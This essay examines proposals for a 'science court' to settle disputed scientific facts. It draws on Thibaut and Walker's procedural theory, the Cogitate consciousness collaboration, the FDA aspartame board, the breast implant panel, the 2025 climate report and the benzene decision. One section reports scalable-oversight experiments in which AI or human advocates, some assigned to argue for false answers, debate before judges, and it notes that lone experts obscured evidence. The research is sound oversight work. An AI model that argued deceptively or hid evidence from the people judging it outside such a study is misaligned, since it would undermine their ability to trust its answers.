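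They distinguished two kinds of conflict. In a "cognitive conflict", everyone benefits from finding the right answer. Their model was scientific research, in which two astronomers who disagree about the distance to a star both want the right figure. In a "conflict of interest", one party's gain is the other's loss, as when two heirs claim the same house. People judge the result of the first kind by whether it is true and the second by whether it is just. Accuracy matters more in science partly because other people will keep relying on the finding, whereas the facts found in a lawsuit usually stop mattering once the parties have divided the money.

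Thibaut and Walker then distinguished "decision control", the power to settle the outcome, from "process control", the power to find and select the evidence. In an inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, the court has both. In an adversary procedure, the court decides but the parties gather and present most of the evidence. Thibaut and Walker argued that a neutral investigator is better at finding the truth, because she can follow a single plan of search and has no reason to slant her findings. Parties who present their own cases may slant the evidence, but they are more likely to feel they had a fair chance to influence the outcome. They therefore recommended an inquisitorial procedure for scientific questions and an adversary one for lawsuits.

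Thibaut and Walker proposed two stages for the few disputes that involve both truth and interests. A panel would first investigate the facts, and the opposing interests would then argue about what to do. Kantrowitz's mixed decisions seem to be disputes of this kind. Thibaut and Walker agreed with him that scientists should judge the science and that someone else should settle the rest, but they disagreed about who should gather the evidence. Under their proposal, the panel in the saccharin case would have to collect the rat studies and call the toxicologists itself, instead of leaving this to the soft-drink makers and the consumer group.

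The theory fits astronomers better than it fits soft-drink makers. A company that will lose its market if saccharin causes cancer does not share an interest in finding the right answer, even though the question is scientific. A neutral investigator may have to depend on that company for data, and nobody at the hearing would have a strong motive to point out what she had missed. Letting the panel call its own witnesses and both sides question them would keep some of the advantages of each procedure.

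### What the experiments found

Thibaut and Walker drew on experiments with simulated legal cases, but the results did not favour one side as strongly as their theory did. In one experiment that Sevier describes, participants gathered facts and passed them to a court, either as an advocate for a client or as a neutral investigator. The two groups searched about equally hard. But the advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while the investigators reported favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly the proportions they had found. Other researchers later got the same result.

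A second advocate can supply the facts that the first leaves out, but only if he knows about them. This result is therefore another reason to require both sides to disclose their data before a hearing.

Another experiment supported using opposing advocates. The researchers told decision-makers how earlier, similar cases had ended. These outcomes influenced the judgments of those who used the inquisitorial procedure, but not of those who heard opposing advocates. A toxicologist who has investigated five false alarms about sweeteners might likewise dismiss a sixth alarm too quickly if no one argues for it.

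People's preferences between the procedures also matter, because a finding that nobody trusts is of little use. In one study, Americans thought adversary procedure was fairer, while Dutch participants thought inquisitorial procedure was. Sevier's studies found that the public associates adversary procedure with fairness and inquisitorial procedure with factual accuracy, and accepts a decision more readily when the procedure suits the dispute. Sevier's earlier article, *Redesigning the Science Court* (2014), proposed a specialised court for lawsuits that combined features of both. Litigants in his experiments preferred it to other reforms of scientific evidence and expected it to be more accurate. These results measure opinions, and people can be wrong about which procedure finds the truth.

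The most useful measurements of accuracy come from computer science, where some researchers are studying how people could check the answers of AI systems that know more than they do. These researchers have tested whether it helps to have two informed advocates argue in front of a less informed judge.

Julian Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used people as the advocates. Judges had to choose between two answers to a hard question about a text they had not read. In each debate, two experts who had read the text argued before the judge, one for the right answer and one for the wrong one, and both could show short quotations. Other judges heard from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84 per cent of the debates and 74 per cent of the single-expert sessions. The researchers traced about half of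 the mistakes in the single-expert sessions to the expert obscuring the relevant evidence, which an opponent is supposed to prevent.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the advocates. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the source text nor any arguments. The judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This is encouraging because, in this task, greater skill seems to have helped the advocate for the true answer more than the advocate for the false one.

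Debate does not always help. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that judges did no better on similar questions after reading two rounds of written argument than after reading none. Michael's judges could question the experts and continue the debate until they were ready to decide, which may partly explain the difference. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges as well as advocates. Debate helped when the advocates had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when they had no such advantage.

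A 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, is closer to the disputes a science court would hear. People judged disputed factual claims about Covid-19 with help from either two opposing AI advisers or a single one. Debate improved accuracy by about ten percentage points overall compared with a single adviser. It helped even sceptics, who began with the wrong answer, but they gained only about 5 points, while people who already held mainstream views gained about 15.

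These experiments suggest that a judge who cannot trust a single expert should also hear from an opponent. They do not compare debate with an honest committee, because the researchers often told the lone expert in the main comparisons to defend a falsehood. The researchers also had to choose questions with known answers to score the judges. In the reading tasks, an advocate could sometimes win by quoting the right sentence. No quotation can settle Weinberg's question about mice and low doses of radiation, and a judge who hears two skilled advocates on it may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

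### When rivals design the experiment together

When the data to settle a dispute do not exist, the opposing scientists can sometimes collect them through an adversarial collaboration. They design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. The largest recent example tested two theories of consciousness. The Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of both theories and neutral researchers, published its results in *Nature* in 2025.

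Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how closely the parts of a system work together as a whole, and its supporters expected the important activity at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain makes information about it widely available, and that the front of the brain is central to this process. The consortium showed images to 256 people for different lengths of time and recorded their brain activity by three methods. Under the first theory, areas at the back should have stayed active and synchronized for as long as an image was visible. Under the second, there should have been a burst of activity at the front when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

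Each theory was partly right but wrong about something important. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, as integrated information theory predicted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony that the theory also required. They found some information about the images at the front of the brain, but less than workspace theory predicted, and they generally did not find the second burst of activity it predicted when the image vanished.

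Neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory stressed the lasting activity at the back of the brain and suggested that the recordings might have been too limited to detect the synchrony. Supporters of workspace theory stressed the information at the front and questioned whether the missing burst was as damaging as it looked. The dispute continued in the wider field too. After the consortium announced preliminary results in 2023, 124 researchers signed a letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and complained that the experiment had tested predictions with little connection to the theory's central ideas.

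The collaboration failed to convert opponents. It did better by the standard of a science court, which needs findings on precise claims but doesn't need the experts to change their minds. A neutral reader now knows that two specific predictions failed a test their supporters had agreed to. The letter points to a weakness in the procedure, because the two camps chose the predictions and other scientists thought they had chosen badly. A science court could reduce this problem by letting outsiders comment on the wording before the hearing. But this study took more than five years, so a court could not run one like it when an official needs an answer in months.

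### Judges from neighbouring fields

The task force wanted the judges to be scientists who worked in fields close to the disputed question but not on the question itself. According to Jurs, the lawyer Richard Talbott saw a contradiction in this, because anyone who understands the dispute well enough to judge it has probably "developed rather clear and firmly held views" about the answer, so the rule against bias would exclude all the competent judges. Nelkin also doubted that anyone could find judges without a predisposition.

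The case of Sally Clark suggests that an outsider can sometimes be the best judge. Clark was an English lawyer whose two baby sons died suddenly, and a jury convicted her of murdering them. A paediatrician had testified that the chance of two such natural deaths in one family was 1 in 73 million. As Sevier explains, he took the chance of one death, 1 in 8,543, and multiplied it by itself. This is correct only if a first death doesn't affect the chance of a second, but brothers share genes and a home. If a family that had lost one baby had, say, a 1 in 100 chance of losing another, the figure would be about 1 in 850,000. None of the lawyers, jurors or judges caught the mistake at first, and Clark spent more than three years in prison before a court overturned her conviction. A statistician with no views about infant death could quickly have asked whether one death made another more likely.

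Scientific judges are good at catching errors of method, because these are often the same in many fields. They are less help when the dispute depends on specialised knowledge, such as whether a particular strain of rat gets tumours unusually easily. They also bring the habits of their own disciplines. A panel of three toxicologists might undervalue studies of people without noticing. The soft-drink makers' right to object to individual judges would not help much, because no single judge would look biased.

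The obvious precaution is to choose judges from different disciplines. Jasanoff reports that the Environmental Protection Agency informally did something similar when it chose experts with a range of scientific and philosophical positions for its Science Advisory Board. Scientists had vigorously rejected a plan to give industry and environmental groups their own representatives on the board. The informal method worked, but it left a good deal of power with the officials who chose the experts. In a science court, the case managers could limit this power by choosing judges together from a list that scientific societies drew up.

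### A hearing with no judges

Barry Casper thought scientific judges were unnecessary, because officials could weigh the experts' arguments themselves and the public should take part much earlier. Mazur later gave up on judges because, after his trials, he expected them to write "not answerable with the current state of knowledge" about every claim still in dispute. He would have kept only the referee, to help the opposing experts list what they agreed and disagreed about.

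Holding the hearing without judges avoids having to find unbiased ones and makes the procedure cheaper. Experts might also be more willing to take part, since no ruling can go against them. Mazur thought this format "ought to satisfy critics" who feared an authoritarian court.

But either side can keep a claim on the disputed list just by refusing to accept it. Suppose ten sound studies find that saccharin does not raise the risk of bladder cancer by half or more. The consumer group could still dispute the claim, and it would appear on the list next to questions on which nobody has data. An official who could not assess the studies herself could not tell that claim from the open questions. The rule would help whoever benefits from the appearance of doubt, which is often the party that wants nothing to change.

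Without judges, an official would also have no neutral estimate of how likely the disputed claims are to be true. Mediation makes most sense as the first stage of a hearing, or as the whole hearing when the two sides narrow their dispute to something everyone agrees no one can yet estimate.

### Citizens as judges

Pamuk would give the decision to a jury of randomly chosen citizens. Rival scientists would present their cases and cross-examine each other, as Kantrowitz wanted, but they would argue about a policy question, such as whether to close schools in a pandemic. The jurors would discuss the arguments in light of their own values and then recommend one of the two positions. Pamuk explains in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* that she found the original proposal elitist because only scientists took part, and that she does not think people can debate the science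 separately from the policy it will serve.

A citizen jury answers the Minnesota farmers' complaint better than any panel of scientists, because its members could consider whether the region needed the power line and whether it was fair to take people's land for it. They could also notice values that two well-paid experts share. Arguing in public might make scientists more careful, since an expert who has to explain a calculation to a jury may discover that part of it rests on a moral choice.

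The drawback is that the jury's answer mixes facts and values again. If the jurors recommend keeping schools open, an official cannot tell whether they thought children rarely spread the disease or thought education was worth the extra deaths. If new evidence then shows that children spread it easily, the official will not know whether the recommendation still stands. The jury also has to choose between two positions, so Jasanoff's worry about a third view applies more strongly to it than to judges who rule on separate claims.

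The most common objection is that ordinary people don't know enough science. Pamuk agrees that a citizen court would need better scientific literacy, but says that jurors would not need a doctorate. Much depends on whether an opposing expert can explain a technical flaw clearly. She criticises an early Covid-19 study in which Stanford researchers tested Californians for antibodies and concluded that the virus had infected far more people, and was therefore far less deadly, than others believed. Suppose that 2 per cent of the people in such a study test positive, and that the test gives a positive result for 1 per cent of people who have never had the disease. About half of the positive results are then false, so the true number of infections is about half what it seems. Most jurors could follow this if an expert explained it, though few would think of it themselves.

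A larger jury can make up for some lack of expertise. Suppose three scientists each have a 70 per cent chance of judging a claim correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them will be right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78 per cent. On the same assumption, twenty-one citizens who each have a 60 per cent chance would do slightly better, at about 83 per cent. But jurors who listen to the same experts will tend to make the same mistakes, and a larger jury won't help if one misleading graph fools most of them. The debate experiments are somewhat encouraging, because their judges knew less than the advocates and still gained from hearing both sides. Covid sceptics gained less, which suggests that jurors who arrive with strong views may benefit less from the arguments.

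In 1981, William Luneburg and Mark Nordenberg suggested a compromise for complicated lawsuits, a special jury of college-educated people. They argued that education makes people better at learning unfamiliar material. Such a jury would probably follow the statistics more easily, but it would be less representative of the people who have to live with the decision, and representing them is the main reason for having citizens judge.

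A better compromise would use both scientists and citizens, following Thibaut and Walker's two stages. Scientists would publish probabilities for the disputed claims, such as whether an antibody test is reliable. A citizen jury would then hear arguments about what to do, and would decide questions of value such as how much a year of schooling is worth. This would take longer and cost more than either stage alone. In Kantrowitz's scheme elected officials already decide what to do, so adding a jury is worth the expense mainly when people do not trust those officials to weigh the competing interests fairly.

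### The fear of an official truth

Some critics thought any body of scientists with the power to rule on facts would be dangerous. The biologist Barry Commoner called the science court "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science". At the Leesburg meeting, others asked whether a little-known scientist could challenge a supreme court of science. Nelkin feared that people would overlook the judges' caveats and read the findings as more definite than intended. Jurs also records a worry that scientists with minority views might find it harder to get research funding after a ruling against them.

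The founders answered that their procedure gave dissenters more opportunity than they already had. A critic whom an advisory committee would have ignored could become a case manager and question the leading experts in public. The judges' findings would be public, provisional and non-binding.

This is a good answer if the alternative is a committee that meets in private. Pamuk told Undark that American advisers have long tended to argue in private and then present a united front. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, senior American officials agreed in public that masks did not help, although scientists were debating the evidence among themselves. When the advice changed in April 2020, many people did not trust it. Officials had given the public an official truth without any science court, and people had not heard the doubts that would have made the change easier to understand.

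Still, the founders' reply does not fully answer Nelkin's point. A finding that follows a public contest looks more like a verdict than a committee's advice does, and the losing side has already had its chance to argue. Matheny and Williams warned that this "false validity" could discourage further research. The judges can reduce that risk by publishing any disagreement among themselves and stating what new result would change their minds. A scientist who later obtained that result could cite the court's statement when requesting another hearing.

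## What happened when governments and courts used similar procedures?

The United States government never held the trial that the task force planned, but in January 1980 the Food and Drug Administration held a hearing much like it. Three scientists from outside the agency heard other scientists argue over whether the artificial sweetener aspartame harms the brain. Unlike the judges in Kantrowitz's scheme, the three had legal power. Their decision would stand unless the head of the agency overturned it, and he overturned half of it.

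### The aspartame board

The US Food and Drug Administration first approved aspartame, for use in dry foods, in July 1974. A month later, the approval drew objections from John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how amino acids affect the brains of animals, and the consumer lawyer James Turner. They gave up their right to a formal hearing before an administrative law judge in return for a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of scientists. The agency had never used such a board before.

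The parties managed to find acceptable judges, which critics of the science court had doubted anyone could do. GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987) reports that the objectors, the manufacturer G.D. Searle and the agency's food scientists each nominated five people, and the acting commissioner chose one from each list. The panel consisted of a neuroanatomist, a pathologist and a nutritional biochemist. Two of the three worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jasanoff notes that critics complained of possible disciplinary and institutional bias. But each party had nominated one of the judges, so none could easily call the whole panel hostile.

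The board had to answer two questions of fact, whether aspartame could cause brain damage and whether it might cause brain tumours in rats. It also had to decide whether the agency should allow aspartame in food, a question that Kantrowitz would have kept from the judges. The hearing lasted three days, and scientists did all the questioning.

That October, the board ruled against Olney on brain damage. According to figures in FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), a 60-kilogram adult would have to drink about 24 litres of sweetened drink at one sitting before one of aspartame's ingredients reached a blood level that might harm a fetus. But the board sided with Olney on tumours because it thought Searle's studies had not ruled them out, and it withdrew approval pending more tests. UPI's *NutraSweet* (1987) gives the vote as 3–0.

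Much of the argument about tumours concerned one two-year study, which GAO's figures allow us to set out:

| Group | Rats | Brain tumours | Share with tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aspartame | 120 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Lowest dose | 80 | 4 | 5.0% |
| Second dose | 80 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Third dose | 80 | 5 | 6.3% |
| Highest dose | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

The board combined the two lower-dose groups into one and the two higher-dose groups into another. The share of rats with tumours then seemed to rise with the dose, from under 1 per cent to about 3 and then about 4, as it would if aspartame caused the tumours. The agency's food scientists replied that researchers must analyse the groups as they designed them, because anyone who tries enough groupings will eventually find a pattern. In the original groups, the share goes up and down as the dose increases.

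The results could reasonably be read either way. If aspartame had no effect, the untreated rats would have one or none of the 13 tumours by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Most scientists would not call that statistically significant, but it isn't reassuring either.

### Why the commissioner overruled it

The commissioner agreed with the board about brain damage and adopted its reasoning. In July 1981 he reversed its decision on tumours, and he had some good reasons. The board had written that two treated rats died of tumours at 8 and 16 weeks of age, which it took as a warning sign, but they had died at about 69 and 76 weeks. The board had also dismissed another of Searle's studies because 3.5 per cent of the untreated rats had brain tumours, a rate it called "bizarre" beside published rates of under 1 per cent. But researchers in some of the published studies had probably missed tumours.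 In one, they examined an organ under the microscope only if it looked abnormal. The commissioner preferred National Cancer Institute figures for untreated rats of the same strain, from the same supplier. Eight of those 368 rats, or 2.2 per cent, had brain tumours. In the combined control groups of Searle's studies, he counted 7 in 356 rats, or about 2 per cent.

It is less clear that the commissioner was right to approve aspartame. The law required Searle to show a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, and three of his five advisers on the tumour question did not think the studies conclusively showed that aspartame was safe. One of them, the statistician Satya Dubey, found the tumour data so "worrisome" that he could not recommend approval, UPI reported. The statisticians calculated that if aspartame gave brain tumours to an extra five rats in every 100, the studies had only a 28 per cent chance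 of detecting it. To raise that to 90 per cent, Searle would have needed 320 rats of each sex at each dose, instead of the 40 it used in the two-year study. Other advisers answered that the rats had eaten hundreds of times as much aspartame as the agency considered acceptable for people, which made up for their small number.

The commissioner also relied on a new Japanese study that arrived after the board had finished and that none of the hearing's participants had examined. A public hearing is supposed to prevent reliance on such untested evidence, although he said he used the study only as additional support. GAO found no evidence that anyone had pressed him to approve the sweetener, and the doubters on his staff said he had heard their concerns. He told GAO's investigators that "nothing is ever going to happen" if an official waits for unanimity.

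The board and the commissioner applied the same legal standard to much the same data, and each gave a yes-or-no answer in a doubtful case. If the board had estimated how likely aspartame was to cause tumours, readers could have seen how much of the disagreement was about the evidence from rats and how much was about what counts as reasonable certainty.

Jasanoff describes the board's judgments as only advisory and doubts that they improved the agency's assessment much. Her first point understates the board's power, since its decision had the same legal status as an administrative law judge's initial ruling. That status was useful because the commissioner could not ignore the board, so he published a detailed account of where he thought it had gone wrong. The board's answer on brain damage, the objection that had started the dispute, stood.

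The scope of the hearing caused trouble, as it had in Minnesota. Turner wanted the board to examine how carefully Searle had carried out its studies, and showed it a photograph of animal feed with large lumps of a test chemical that the rats might have avoided. The board refused, because auditors had already spent more than two years checking the studies. The commissioner later concluded that no rat in the study had been given the feed in the photograph. The board also could not consider fizzy drinks, which were likely to become the biggest use of aspartame, because the agency had not yet ruled on that use. The agency approved it in 1983.

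The dispute took seven years from the first objection to the final decision. The audit and preparation for the hearing took up most of that time. The board took eight months to write its decision, and the commissioner took nine more to review it.

The agency used the procedure once more, in 1983, for the contraceptive Depo-Provera. In 1985 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which had once offered to run a science court itself, reviewed both hearings. It cited a study that attributed much of the cost and delay to management problems the agency could fix, and recommended that other agencies try similar boards. Its suggestions included appointing the chair at the start, giving the scientists more administrative help, and separating the scientific questions from the policy ones as far as possible.

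### Does cross-examination make a hearing slow?

Olney and Turner would otherwise have had a trial-type hearing, in which witnesses testify and opposing lawyers cross-examine them. American agencies sometimes have to make general rules this way too. The usual warning against doing so is the decade-long hearing on how much of peanut butter should be peanuts, which led to a rule requiring 90 per cent. Field points out that this story comes from a former chairman of the Administrative Conference, through a footnote in a court opinion.

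The peanut butter hearing is a poor guide to how long a science court would take. The dispute was over how many peanuts a product must contain to be called peanut butter. A science court would have refused that question because measurement cannot settle it. The participants also had no deadline, and makers of cheaper peanut butter could keep selling it during the hearing.

Agencies can be slow even without cross-examination. To make a rule, an agency usually publishes a proposal, invites written comments and answers them. Field cites a Carnegie commission, which reported in 1993 that this process took the Environmental Protection Agency about five years per rule, by the agency's own estimate. The commission found that finished rules tended to stay "frozen in place" when the science changed, because revising them was so much work. Field wonders whether some members of Congress demand trial-type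 hearings because they hope no rule will result.

Field has a better objection to courtroom methods, similar to Weinberg's. Watching a toxicologist's manner under cross-examination probably doesn't help anyone choose between two interpretations of a rat study. A science court could therefore take many answers in writing.

### Neutral panels without opposing advocates

From 1977 to 2013 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, held consensus conferences on disputed treatments and tests. Researchers presented their evidence in public to a panel of doctors, scientists and others who had not taken sides. The panel then wrote a statement in private, often overnight, and read it out the next day. Planning took many months, but the conference usually lasted less than three days. As in a science court, the judges were separate from the experts who argued. But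 no advocate was assigned to cross-examine the other side, and the panel was expected to agree.

The NIH consensus conferences gave quick answers, but doctors often ignored them. RAND researchers who studied medical practice in the 1980s found that most of the conference statements they examined had little effect on it, even when the statements reached the right doctors. Itzhak Jacoby's 1993 article on the programme in RISK: Health, Safety & Environment was titled *Consensus Development at NIH: What Went Wrong*.

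In January 1997 the panel at a later conference considered whether women in their forties should have regular X-ray screening for breast cancer. Kantrowitz had counted much the same question as an early success for the science court. The panel concluded that the evidence did not justify recommending screening to all women in their forties, and that each woman should decide for herself. The director of the National Cancer Institute publicly criticised the statement, and the Senate voted 98–0 in support of screening. By the end of March the institute was advising women in their forties to have a mammogram every one or two years.

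The panel had made itself easier to attack by mixing a finding with advice. If it had published only how many deaths screening prevents and how many false alarms it causes, a senator who disagreed would have had to dispute the numbers or say openly that he weighed the benefits and harms differently, though he might still have voted the same way.

Courts have used neutral panels too. In the 1990s thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that leaking silicone had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Each side had its own experts, and juries had reached conflicting verdicts. In 1996 Sam Pointer, the federal judge coordinating the cases, appointed an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist to review the evidence. Two years later they reported finding no convincing evidence that implants caused these diseases.

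This panel was more like a science court than the consensus conferences were. Lawyers for both sides could submit studies and question the four scientists about their conclusions, and they recorded the testimony so that other courts could use it. The women's lawyers objected that one member had financial dealings with a manufacturer, but Pointer kept him on. The report did not decide any woman's case, but it made the claims about these diseases much harder to win. A committee of the Institute of Medicine independently reached the same conclusion the following year. The finding came too late for Dow Corning, the best-known manufacturer, which had filed for bankruptcy in 1995. A panel at the start of the litigation might have saved both sides a lot of money, though it would have had fewer studies to review.

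### The climate report of 2025

In the spring of 2025 the American Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose four scientists and an economist to review the evidence on climate change. All five were well known for doubting mainstream assessments. They finished a draft in about two months, and the Department of Energy published the report in July. The group argued that warming from carbon dioxide appeared to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that very aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good. On the day the report came out, the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. American limits on car emissions depended on that finding.

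One of the five, the physicist Steven Koonin, had proposed in 2017 that critics and defenders of the mainstream view answer each other in public, which would have resembled a science court. The 2025 report did not resemble one, because the critics wrote it alone, on questions that they and the department had chosen, and no neutral party judged the result. Other scientists could submit comments after it was published. In September, more than 85 of them published a joint reply of over 400 pages, accusing the five of selecting evidence and misrepresenting research. Readers then had two long documents but no finding on the points in dispute, such as those about hurricanes.

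Two environmental groups had sued in August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires most committees that advise the government to have balanced membership and meet in public. Wright dissolved the advisory group in September. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law. When the Environmental Protection Agency completed the repeal the next month, it relied on its interpretation of its legal powers, not on the report.

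Mainstream scientists have not always welcomed the same law. Field recalls that in 1997 a court applied it to the committees of the National Academy of Sciences. Congress passed an exemption within days of its introduction, and the President signed it little more than a month later. An establishment committee may well reach better conclusions in private than five dissenters would, but in both cases the public has to trust the group's selection of evidence.

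A fair hearing might have helped the dissenters if they were right on some points. Specific claims, such as how the warming rate in a set of climate models compares with satellite measurements, are suitable for a science court. The two sides could have agreed on the period and the measurements, and the judges could have ruled on each claim. The department chose only one side, which made it easy for opponents to dismiss the whole report because of how it was produced.

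### Jurs's Court of Scientific Jurisdiction

None of these panels was permanent, so each had to work out its own procedure. In 2010 Jurs proposed that Congress create a permanent federal court, the Court of Scientific Jurisdiction, for lawsuits that depend on difficult science, but Congress has not done so. Since 1993 the Supreme Court has required federal judges to check that expert testimony is reliable before a jury hears it, but Jurs cites surveys suggesting that many judges don't understand basic ideas such as error rates well enough to do this.

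He borrowed from the task force the idea of judges from neighbouring fields, and he wanted them to set out important rulings in much the same parts as its report. In most other ways his court is a different institution:

| | Kantrowitz's science court | Jurs's court |
|---|---|---|
| What it hears | Disputed facts behind a public decision | Lawsuits, usually between citizens of different states |
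| Who judges | A group of scientists | A judge with scientific training, and a jury where the Constitution gives a right to one |
| Where evidence comes from | The two case managers | The parties, plus the judge's own questions and knowledge |
| Effect of a decision | None in law | Binding, with a right of appeal |
| If one side refuses to take part | There may be no hearing | The case goes ahead, and that side may lose |

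The court's power to bind the parties solves the problem of parties refusing to take part, which stopped several of the early trials, because a defendant who stays away risks losing. But the court would not hear most of the disputes that worried Kantrowitz, because regulatory agencies would still handle questions such as whether to allow a food additive.

Jurs argues that a judge with scientific training should use what she already knows, because two partisan experts may both leave out something important. This could have helped Sally Clark. But the parties cannot cross-examine the judge, so if she misremembers a study, as the aspartame board did with a rat study, they may find out only when they read her ruling. She could reduce this risk by telling both sides what she intends to rely on and letting them respond before she decides.

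The jury would hear only evidence that the judge had accepted as reliable, but it could still find for one party without explaining which scientific claims it believed. The judge's written rulings would therefore be more useful to other courts than the verdicts. Jurs accepts unexplained verdicts because the right to a jury is constitutional, and he quotes Justice Stephen Breyer's view that respecting that right will sometimes produce a scientifically incorrect result.

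Jurs looks mainly to bankruptcy, business and patent courts for evidence that specialised courts work. Rochelle Dreyfuss studied the federal patent appeals court and found that it had made patent law more uniform and easier to apply in its first five years. Her finding is a good reason to expect consistent rulings from a science court, but consistent rulings can still be wrong about the science.

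### Which features mattered

Letting the opposing parties correct the judges was more useful than courtroom formality. The distinguished scientists on the aspartame board heard three days of argument and still got the ages of two rats wrong by more than a year. The agency and Searle caught the mistake because they could file objections after the decision. The task force's plan had no such step. A science court should give both case managers its draft findings and a few weeks to point out factual errors.

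Involving both sides in choosing the judges also helped. The aspartame objectors had helped choose the panel, which sided with them on tumours. The commissioner eventually ruled against them, but he had to explain why. The scientists who opposed the 2025 climate report had no comparable say, so they had little reason to accept anything in it.

Legal power made people take part and made officials respond, but it did not make them agree. The commissioner reversed a board's decision that would otherwise have been binding. The four scientists in the implant litigation decided no cases but influenced many, because judges across the country had to rule on the same question and had no better answer available. By contrast, the officials and senators who rejected the mammography panel's statement already had a view about screening, and nothing obliged them to say which of its findings they thought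 were wrong.

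## How would a finding change a decision about regulation or research?

Officials could ignore a science court's findings, as the senators ignored the mammography panel's, but a finding could still affect a decision. An agency might have to respond to it when writing a general rule or licensing a single product. A research funder could use it when deciding whether to continue funding. If someone sued over one of these decisions, the judge could read the finding.

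A finding can change a decision only if the decision depends on the disputed fact. *Which Scientist Do You Believe?* (Field 1995) gives the example of houses near power lines, which lose value if buyers fear the electric fields, even if the fields are harmless. Field thinks that when the owners sue for that loss, it should not matter whether the fear is justified. A utility could therefore have to compensate the owners even if a science court found the fields harmless.

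### General rules and single cases

Field would use science courts mainly for general rules, because rules govern future conduct and must be consistent with the laws of nature. A rule about a type of reactor depends on how such reactors behave. A decision about one plant also depends on what happened there, such as whether the workers welded properly, and a panel of scientists has no special skill at finding that out. One finding about a reactor type can also apply to every plant the rule covers, which makes an expensive hearing easier to justify.

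In the United States, a science court's finding could enter a regulatory decision through public comments on a proposed rule. According to Field, courts expect an agency to give such comments more than a token response. A consumer group could attach a science court's report on saccharin to its comments. The agency could reject the report's findings but would be unwise to do so without giving reasons. The group could not force the agency to hold the hearing, however; Congress or the agency would have to choose a science court. In a case about the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant, the Supreme Court ruled that judges may not routinely require more procedure than the law does, even on complex technical questions.

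The distinction between rules and single cases is not always clear. The aspartame hearing concerned one product, but whether a chemical causes tumours doesn't depend on where people eat it. It may be more useful to ask whether a finding would still apply in the next case. If judges found that a certain valve often fails, officials could use that finding in fifty licensing decisions and check separately how each plant had installed the valve.

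Trial judges could also hold small science courts. Field describes a conference at which Albert Scherr, a lawyer who had contested DNA evidence in New Hampshire, said that the rules on neutral experts already let most judges do this when they decide whether to admit evidence. Scherr doubted that many judges had the money. In one of his own cases, the two sides had already spent more than $100,000 on experts alone.

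### The benzene decision

A 1980 Supreme Court decision shows how much a rule can depend on a finding about risk. Benzene, a liquid found in petrol and many solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, allowed 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air until 1978, when it lowered the limit to 1 part per million.

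OSHA had little evidence about exposures below the old limit. One study had found three deaths from leukaemia among 594 workers, when 0.2 would be expected, but all three workers had probably been exposed to other chemicals that might cause cancer. OSHA relied instead on its general policy, which was to assume that a cancer-causing substance had no safe level unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that the industries could meet.

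In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (Stevens, 1980), the Court struck down OSHA's new limit. Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, and that OSHA first had to find that the old limit left workers facing a significant risk. In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, he added that OSHA had to show this was more likely than not. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well call the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal. OSHA did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty", and it could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

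A science court could have supplied much of what was missing. An industry witness had estimated that, even on the most cautious assumptions, existing exposures would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. OSHA refused to rely on this estimate, and Stevens cited the refusal as an example of its inadequate findings. At that rate, 15 of 30,000 workers would die over a 45-year career, or one in 2,000. This is half the risk in his petrol example and 500,000 times the risk in his water example. The industry's own figure might have helped the agency's case, though it was only an upper limit. At a public hearing, each side could have tested the assumptions behind it.

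The agency would still have had to decide whether one death in 2,000 was significant. Stevens left that decision to OSHA in the first instance. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Chief Justice Burger thought the Secretary of Labor had wide discretion over it once he had considered the facts. This is close to the separation Kantrowitz wanted.

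The Court's test can also hide that judgement. In 1985 the Secretary considered tighter limits on dust in cottonseed mills. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, all the medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological effect and recommended medical checks for the workers. The Secretary nevertheless found "not sufficient evidence of significant risk" that could be substantially reduced by lower limits. This phrase doesn't show whether he thought the risk was small or the evidence was weak. A range of probabilities from a science court would have helped to show which.

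### Who gains from delay

OSHA first tried to impose the lower benzene limit as an emergency measure in May 1977, but a court blocked it two days before it was due to take effect. When the Supreme Court ruled in July 1980, the limit was still 10 parts per million. During those three years, employers avoided the cost of meeting the lower limit, and any workers it would have protected remained exposed to the higher level.

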